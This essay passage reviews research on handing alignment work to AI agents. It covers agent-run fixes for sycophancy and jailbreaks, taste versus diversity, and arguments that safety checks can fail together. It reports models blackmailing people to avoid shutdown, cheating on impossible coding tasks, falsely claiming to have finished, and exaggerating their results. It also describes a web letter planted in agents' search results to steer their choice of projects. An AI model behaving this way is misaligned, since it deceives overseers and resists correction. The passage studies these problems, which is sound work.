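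The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random measurement error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest-scoring one would typically appear about eight points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The held-out benchmarks partly guard against it, since a method that was merely lucky on one set of tests should not keep its advantage on another.

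Anthropic emphasizes that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six human proposals. In Anthropic's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents' method was 20% better.

The best human and AI methods for reducing deception were also based on much the same idea. Both trained the model to give the answer it would give without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. They differed mainly in how they chose those examples and protected the model's other abilities, so the agents probably gained more here from repeated testing than from a better starting idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

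### What people had already decided

The three studies left the agents different amounts of freedom.

| Study | What people fixed | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| A3 (March) | An example of the fault, the correct behaviour, the AI judge, the targets and the main training technique | Explanations of the fault, training examples, data mixture and settings |
| Weak-to-strong (April) | The problem, the models, the data, PGR as the score and a vague direction for each agent | Methods, experiments and when to abandon an idea |
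| Ten failures (August) | The failures, the models, the benchmarks, the capability checks, the permitted data and the time per attempt | Methods, training data and what to try next |

The choice of benchmarks in August mattered a great deal. When one team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, respectively. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three jailbreak teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, but the winning methods were on average hardly better than the untrained model on tests the teams had not optimized for.

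The agents' methods therefore generalized partly because people had chosen several different measures of the same fault. Noticing that one benchmark was too narrow is part of research taste, and the researchers had done this before the search began, so the agents did not have to.

The researchers also anticipated that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, so their rules disqualified any submission that refused too many harmless ones. In a week-long run on a larger model, this excluded the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48 on a combined safety score. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6. Without that rule, the agents would have selected a much less helpful model.

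*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises a broader form of this objection, that benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. The August results are still strong evidence that agents can do useful work on such tasks, which include a good deal of everyday alignment research.

### Why did directions help in April but not in August?

In August, Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. They launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 that began without one. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Both groups ended with similar scores.

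Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. For jailbreaks, the researchers did seven runs each with teams given no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose agents each had their own. The teams with five ideas started with more variety than those sharing one (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team later had only about 0.4 bits. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

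This result may differ from April's because the agents received different kinds of help. In April each agent got a vague direction and had to find its own method, while in August each got a detailed proposal that it had to implement first. The April researchers had also found that detailed ideas worked badly, though Claude had written those. Vague directions may help because they lead agents to try different things without committing them to a method that may not work.

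The tasks also differed. In April the known methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was a lot to gain from trying other methods. For many of the August failures, the literature already contained a good approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In Kitcher's model of rival methods, a group likewise gains less from dividing its effort among methods when one is much more likely to work than the others.

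The unguided August agents had also read a survey of earlier methods. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29% of the gap, and agents without it closed 21%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and note that repeated runs can vary by more than this 8-point difference.

That variation matters for the April trials too. Wen and colleagues compared only one directed team with one undirected team, so some of the difference could have been luck. A better test would set many teams the same problem, giving several vague directions, several detailed proposals and several no help. The difference in the kind of help is the most convincing explanation so far, because the April trials also support it.

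### Is taste needed, or only diversity?

Critics of automated alignment research often object that models lack research taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only choosing directions that produce good results, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". An elegant-sounding idea can do worse than a simple one. Anthropic adds that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a huge number of ideas.

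This can work when attempts are cheap. If each idea independently has a probability *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If one idea in 50 works, a researcher who tries 150 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work twice as often, needs only 75 attempts for the same chance. The better taste saves about 38 hours of computing if each attempt takes half an hour, and almost three years if each takes two weeks and the experiments run one after another. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only in work that takes agents days, so each attempt to fix them could take far longer.

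The formula also assumes that the ideas are independent. A hundred variations on self-training may all fail for the same reason, so running many agents helps only if their ideas vary somewhat. But variety alone is not enough. In April the researchers chose the agents' directions, presumably because they thought each might lead somewhere. Nine directions picked at random from everything a computer can do would have been more diverse but almost certainly useless. The directed team's success is therefore evidence that diversity helps within a range that people with taste have already selected.

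The August evidence for diversity is mixed. Across the ten failures, agents that explored more broadly did not score higher. The runs gained about 80% of their final improvement in the first quarter, when variety was slightly greater, but early attempts usually bring the largest gains. For sycophancy and power seeking, the researchers also ran agents that could test only ideas an AI judge considered surprising. On the benchmarks, these agents' best methods matched or beat the ordinary agents' best. In the Petri audits, the unusual method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

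More attempts also make taste in interpreting results more important, because the best of many methods on a leaderboard is more likely to be lucky or to exploit a flaw in the score. Wen and colleagues accept much of this, and think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without finding shortcuts. On that view, whoever designs the evaluations needs more taste, even though agents can choose methods with less.

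### When every agent picks the same project

Agents can also crowd together when they choose entire projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose an AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had been spread evenly over about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, that number rose to about 890.

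The second number can exceed the number of agents because it measures how rarely their choices coincide. A group of 120 agents has 7,140 possible pairs. If each agent picks at random from 60 equally popular projects, about 119 pairs will pick the same one, compared with about eight if there are 890 projects.

The draw works in stages:

1. The agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each.
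2. It gives each option a weight according to how much promising work the examples suggest.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, because language models are bad at choosing randomly on their own.
4. It divides the chosen option in the same way and repeats the process until it has a single question that it can start to test.

Agents that only listed options and then chose their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no instructions. As in Kitcher's model, agents with the same preferences crowd together, even when they list alternatives first. Choosing by random draw spreads them out, and they don't need to know what the others are doing.

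The draw also sends some agents to projects they consider less promising. Fantl could not measure how much value this sacrifices, but thinks it is usually worthwhile in a crowded field. That depends on how good the agents' weights are. Even the best model in TASTE often disagreed with safety researchers, so an agent's weights may be a poor guide to a project's value. If so, agents lose little by sometimes passing over their favourite, but the draw may still send many of them to weak projects. The draw also cannot select a project that no agent lists.

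Fantl's team put the instructions in an online letter to AI agents and added a link to it to the agents' search results. They tested about 50 versions on roughly 5,300 agents. Changing the letter's title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Agents were more likely to follow advice than orders, and OpenAI's agents often replied that a web page had no authority over their task. Few agents that were only reviewing the literature found the instructions useful. None of the 221 OpenAI agents in this group opened the letter, and 18 of the 70 Opus agents used the draw.

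These tests measured whether agents followed the instructions, not whether their research improved. They also show that a web page can influence which safety problems agents work on, so someone with worse advice could use the same method.

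## Whether open-ended alignment research can be handed to AI

AI agents have beaten human researchers at reducing alignment failures that people had already learned to measure. Open-ended alignment research also deals with questions for which nobody has a good measure, such as whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones.

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping alignment research safe and good. Short of that, agents could do nearly all the work while people check it and step in when they find a problem. That arrangement depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad.

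### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

Alignment researchers often borrow Kuhn's idea and call their subject pre-paradigmatic. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on the term, they have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods, which is why the research group Dovetail frames many of its problems as a search for definitions. Africa (2026) points out in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that researchers talk about a model's "persona", but it could be a cluster in the model's activations, a state the model tends to return to, or something else. They also need a definition of "deceptive alignment" precise enough for them to be confident that a test measures it. Africa's team had not yet found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. Communication engineers were in a similar position before Shannon defined information.

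*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a conversation in which John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, guessed that the right paradigm for the field was about three paradigms away. The post contrasts his view with that of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who works on AI control, meaning safeguards that let people use AI systems safely even if the systems are misaligned. Greenblatt's approach offers useful things to do now, but Wentworth objected that it might not lead to better approaches later. The post's author accepts that control could help people get a huge amount of useful work out of AI. He remembers the conversation only roughly, and Greenblatt doesn't remember it at all.

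The opposing view is that researchers already agree on a good deal. *Pre-paradigmatic* itself notes that they share a cluster of phenomena and problems. A commenter on the post about Wentworth and Greenblatt argues that problems establish a paradigm, because people agree more easily that something doesn't work than on what it really is. Two researchers with incompatible theories of deception can both see that a model has lied, and both will be impressed by a method that stops the lying. The field is also acquiring the usual institutions, such as Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed publication that is open for submissions, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. But like Mullins's stages, institutions show that a group has grown without showing that it is working on the right problem.

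Each view is right about a different part of the subject. Work on jailbreaks or sycophancy in current models looks much like normal science, with familiar methods and public benchmarks. Researchers agree much less about work on whether the results will apply to systems smarter than people.

Researchers could also agree too early. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that high stakes and incompatible frameworks can reward premature consensus. It proposes turning Kuhn's criteria for a good theory into practices that others can audit, such as keeping a register of uncertainties and having adversaries try to break a result. It also adds a criterion Kuhn did not need, the margin of safety that remains under the worst plausible assumptions.

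### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work, based on what it would take to automate each. Direct work means making particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by checking their training data or monitoring them during training. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

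Most importantly, his scheme counts the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research. The people who run experiments usually design the measures too, and he thinks designing them is often the hardest part of their work. But an agent can become very good at raising a score without becoming any better at choosing what to score. Under this scheme, the agents that reduced ten alignment failures in August did empirical research, after people had done much of the conceptual part. The model that wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 did something closer to direct work.

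Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to be automated first, because it needs nearly the same abilities as research that makes AI more capable, which companies are already trying to automate. He therefore sees little need to speed up that automation, and thinks people should prepare better measures for AI agents to aim at. He thinks that if AI could do conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, because it could work out how to do the rest.

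He also describes how a bad measure could make things worse. People might be better at training an aligned system than at measuring how aligned it is. A team that followed its best guess about training could then end up with a safer system than a team that let agents optimize the best available score.

### The case for handing it over

Carlsmith argues that people could first build an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, then use its help to align a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would also meet that description, so building the research AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, though it could still be too hard.

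Whether people can build such a system depends heavily on whether they can evaluate its work. Carlsmith distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by examining its contents or by finding out who wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they must check its work more carefully or learn more about the system.

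He is most optimistic about empirical alignment research, because physicists and biologists have a good record of evaluating similar work, even when no single number measures success. They can ask whether an explanation fits the other data and what it predicts, then run another experiment. People have a much weaker record in philosophy and forecasting, and he thinks conceptual alignment research is more like these fields.

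Automating empirical alignment research could still help with the conceptual work. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, for example by testing whether debates between two AIs help a person reach the right answer. They could also study how models behave on tasks unlike those in their training, and improve the tools for examining models' internals. This work would give people better ways to evaluate conceptual research and better evidence about whether to trust the AI that wrote it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a safe automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he thinks aligning a superintelligence probably will.

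Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt use "conceptual" differently. Carlsmith classes research by how people can check it, so he would not call Einstein's theory of relativity conceptual, because it made predictions that physicists could test. A new benchmark for deception might therefore be empirical for Carlsmith if experiments could show whether it works, but conceptual for Cotton-Barratt whether or not they could. Carlsmith is more optimistic partly because he puts more of the difficult work in the category that he expects people to evaluate well.

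The track record of normal science also depends on conditions that automated research may not share. It took a rival group in Sydney, whose instrument had different weaknesses, to show that most of the radio sources in Ryle's 1955 catalogue did not exist. Alignment researchers can also disagree about the value of empirical work before it is done. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree on the better of two proposals only 77% of the time, even for the clear-cut pairs in the TASTE benchmark. Results might settle some of these disagreements, but only if people agree on what the results mean.

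Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a more practical case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He wants to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. He expects the team to understand the model's work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

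Leike bases his optimism on how quickly recent models improved. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI auditor to put models in tempting situations and another model to judge how they behaved. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved much better than models from May. Simple changes to training had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Claude was also writing almost all of the team's research code by then. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

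He accepts that research taste might be the bottleneck, because his team made little progress in 2025 on training models for hard tasks without a clear measure. But he thinks models could make up for weak taste by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. His team already has scores for several areas, including the performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong training. For other areas, he suggests that people write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimize against it, and revise it when the agents find ways to cheat.

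Leike also points out that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, the team could work up to 20 times as fast without automating taste. This is a good argument for using AI heavily, but the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Delbrück needed very little time to decide to join Emory Ellis's phage experiments, and he spent more than a decade on work that followed from it.

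### Errors that nobody notices

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against handing open-ended alignment research to AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. People would release a new model because of convincing evidence that it was safe, but the evidence would contain mistakes nobody had found.

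In one scenario, each AI agent in a series helps to align the next. Before releasing a new agent, people and the current agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The new agent then helps to assess its successor. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that ten assessments are all right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

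A safety assessment depends on judgments that no single experiment can settle. Researchers cannot give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors when judging such hard-to-supervise tasks, and a model that learns from those judgments would learn the errors too.

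People make such mistakes without AI, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to find:

- Developers train AI on human approval. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is for.
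- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, so reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between results.
- A correct solution for superintelligence may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, so they could not spot a flaw in a similar argument that was wrong.

The first reason implies that a visible improvement can be misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers can recognize 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the reviewers will find no mistakes, but 10 will remain. The model has improved, but the reviewers will trust it more than they should.

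Current models provide some evidence for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. The testers could easily catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the results show that models sometimes mislead people but don't show that people will fail to notice.

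Greenblatt's experience is closer to open-ended alignment research. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, left out problems and stopped early, mostly on large tasks that were hard to check. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes read a write-up and wrongly concluded that the agent had succeeded. Reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because agents that cheated got less done but produced results that looked better.

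This is mostly one researcher's experience with models that developers have since replaced. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer, the tasks where people would most need to rely on the AI's judgment.

### Checks that fail together

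Even if every paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine the evidence. Suppose researchers use three safety checks, each of which misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot that accounts for half of each one's misses. In 5% of cases the flaw falls in the blind spot, and every check misses it. In the other 95%, each check independently misses it about 5.3% of the time, which brings its total back to 10%. The chance that all three miss the flaw is

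0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05.

This is about 50 times as high as before, although each check on its own is exactly as good.

| Number of checks | All miss the flaw if independent | All miss the flaw with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Suppose 20% of new models have such a flaw and the checks never raise a false alarm. A model that passes three independent checks has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being flawed. If the checks share the blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 80. Researchers who assumed independence would be badly overconfident even if they had measured each check's accuracy perfectly.

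Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways research can acquire a shared blind spot. AI agents may have learned from the same data, their human reviewers may have the same biases, or many studies may rely on the same theory. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, but all ten rely on the same account of how a model's personality forms and could fail together if that account is wrong.

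Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These can help with known dependencies, but some will be unknown. People could also ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would then have to trust its judgment of which papers matter.

Leike's suggestion of repeating an interesting experiment many times would catch a lucky result, but repeats by the same model would share its blind spot, like extra rows in the table. A check with different weaknesses is far more valuable. If a fourth check also missed 10% of flaws but did not share the blind spot, the chance that all four missed a flaw would fall from 5% to 0.5%. A human researcher, a model from another developer or an unrelated method might provide such a check, as the Sydney telescope did for Ryle's catalogue. But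 models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a team would have to measure how often they miss the same flaws.

### Tests too dangerous to run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, another researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the test that gives researchers the most direct feedback on an idea is often also the most dangerous. A drug developer learns most by giving the drug to patients, who could die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

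Companies trying to make AI more capable have many fairly safe and fairly direct tests of their research. A research idea may be hard to judge, but if it is good, models trained with it should eventually do better on benchmarks or earn more money. A failed attempt wastes some computing time. But directly testing an alignment method for superintelligence would mean building the superintelligence and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe, and nobody could learn from a failure and try again. The safe alternative is to ask people whether the research looks good, which could reward research that only looks good.

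Griffin warns that AI could then speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Even if alignment is solvable in principle and agents are making real progress on it, the solution might come after the systems that need it have been built.

The whole argument depends on whether researchers can find alignment tests that are both safe enough and direct enough. A sycophancy benchmark, for example, is very safe and measures today's models fairly directly. It will become a less direct test as future models diverge from today's, and nobody knows how quickly it will do so.

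### How each side replies

Anthropic addressed Bowkis and colleagues' argument in its August study by choosing ten alignment failures with public benchmarks, so that measuring the agents' success would not depend on fallible human opinions. This is a good answer for those ten failures, but people still had to judge which benchmarks to use, and the study's trials with single benchmarks showed how much that choice mattered.

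Carlsmith replies that evaluating research is a general problem, and that companies have strong reasons to solve it because they also want AI to do reliable biology and find new ways to train models. He adds that people need only evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence. But he recognizes that alignment may be harder to evaluate than other sciences, and that solutions developed for biology might come too late. Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix problems that customers find hard to notice.

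Bowkis and colleagues see little reason to expect a model that does well at writing or other loosely defined tasks to be good at judging safety evidence. People can usually recognize good writing, so they can train a model to produce it, but they often misjudge safety evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also question whether breaking a large judgment into smaller ones is enough, since someone might still have to decide how relevant an experiment is and then combine answers that all depend on the same assumption.

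Even so, the two sides recommend much of the same research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts can check, and seeing which kinds of AI help lead them to the right answer. Agents could also continue real research projects that finished after their training data ended, so that researchers could compare the results. In another proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Carlsmith hopes automated researchers will run large numbers of experiments like these.

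These experiments would turn part of a hard-to-supervise problem into one with known answers. They could show that a supervision method fails, which would be very useful. Success would be weaker evidence, since a method that helps novices catch up with experts may not help experts judge something nobody understands.

### Would alignment have time to correct its mistakes?

The founders of new fields seldom knew that they had chosen well. Delbrück joined the phage experiments in 1937 to look for a paradox, but the double helix showed in 1953 that genes could be copied without one. Reber searched at the wrong frequency twice. For about twenty years, most coding theorists worked on a kind of code that would not reach Shannon's limit. Later results corrected all these mistakes, which did little harm in the meantime.

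Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physics progressed despite such errors because researchers could keep testing and revising their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if the first clear sign of a mistake is a powerful misaligned system that people have already released.

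Alignment researchers do get quick feedback on existing models, which makes the comparison less discouraging. Google DeepMind's researchers did not need decades to find that a simple probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. If models become more capable gradually, each generation may reveal some mistakes before they become catastrophic. However, Cotton-Barratt worries that the old methods could stop working with any new generation.

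AI could shorten some of the delays that slowed earlier fields. Years passed before others followed up Jansky's discovery, but today a laboratory could assign a hundred agents to a similar result the next morning. But extra workers would not have shortened every delay. Phage researchers could not have found the structure of DNA without X-ray crystallography, which more phage experiments would not have produced. Work on an alignment idea might similarly have to wait for a kind of AI system that does not exist yet.

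Agents can also pursue many ideas at once, whereas Delbrück could follow only one or two. But someone has to recognize the good ones. Suppose agents explore 100 research directions and five are sound. If reviewers approve 20% of the flawed directions and 90% of the sound ones, they will approve 19 flawed directions and four or five sound ones, so about four-fifths of the approved directions will be flawed. Exploring 1,000 directions would produce ten times as many of each, leaving that fraction unchanged.

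In mathematics, a proof checker rejects nearly all the failures, so more attempts produce more theorems. Phage researchers counted plaques, and a colleague could repeat the count the next day. Trying many ideas should therefore help most in the parts of alignment where experiments can rule out bad ones, while in other parts it mainly gives people more ideas to judge.

### Dividing the work

Several researchers have proposed which tasks to delegate to AI now. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests delegating tasks with a numerical score that anyone can verify, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Because the results are easy to check, even untrusted models could do these tasks. People would still choose the scores, work out how AI could cause harm and interpret surprising results. frmsaul also wants the field to build more benchmarks of safety research,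 since companies already use similar benchmarks to automate capabilities research.

Africa divides the work into four levels. The lowest is well-specified work, such as running a known test on a new model. The second is open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy. The third is turning a vague concern into a precise question, and the highest is deciding which directions matter. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all of the lowest level within a year. He thought AI might make people about twice as productive at forming precise questions over the next 18 months, but would not replace their judgment. He advised his team to concentrate on the top two levels and build tools to hand off the lowest one.

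Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of work between people and AI agents might change. Early on, people set the targets and compile the safety assessments. Later, agents invent new lines of research, devise their own measures and write the assessments, while people judge the results and decide what to fund. The table compares these arrangements with those of Cotton-Barratt and Leike.

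| Source | What AI would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| frmsaul | Tasks with a score that anyone can verify | Choose scores, model threats and interpret surprises |
| Cotton-Barratt | Empirical research first, conceptual research if possible | Prepare better measures for the agents |
| Africa | Well-specified work, then more open-ended technical work | Form precise questions and choose directions |
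| *Alignment is not solved* | Most research, including trying many ideas | Read and check the work, and revise the scores |
| Bowkis and colleagues, later stage | New lines of research, measures and safety assessments | Evaluate results and allocate resources |

The later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe is a forecast, and they consider it dangerous with current methods. If an agent invents a flawed measure, every agent that optimizes it will inherit the flaw. In the other arrangements, people keep at least some control over what counts as success. Defining success seems the safest place to keep human effort for now, because a mistake in the definition affects far more research than a mistake in one experiment.

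It is unclear how long that will remain sensible. Africa tentatively expected AI to take 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-specified theoretical work than similar experimental work, but within eight months models had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Mathematicians had already posed those problems, so the results don't refute his forecast about forming precise questions, which runs until September 2027 and rests on quantitative evidence he called thin. Still, the results suggest that a plan for dividing the work should not depend on AI staying weak at any particular level.

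These divisions are also not clear-cut, because an agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to read an ambiguous reply. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such choices affect larger judgments, including whether an experiment is valid. A senior researcher who reads only the final report could keep formal control over the direction while depending on hundreds of choices they never saw. Repeating a random sample of the experiments from the raw data would be slow, but it would reveal some of these choices.

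Africa advises hiring people with good taste rather than people who would mainly carry out well-specified work, because AI will soon do that work. But many people with good taste may have acquired it by doing such work, so alignment groups may need to let trainees run some experiments themselves, even when an AI agent could run them faster.
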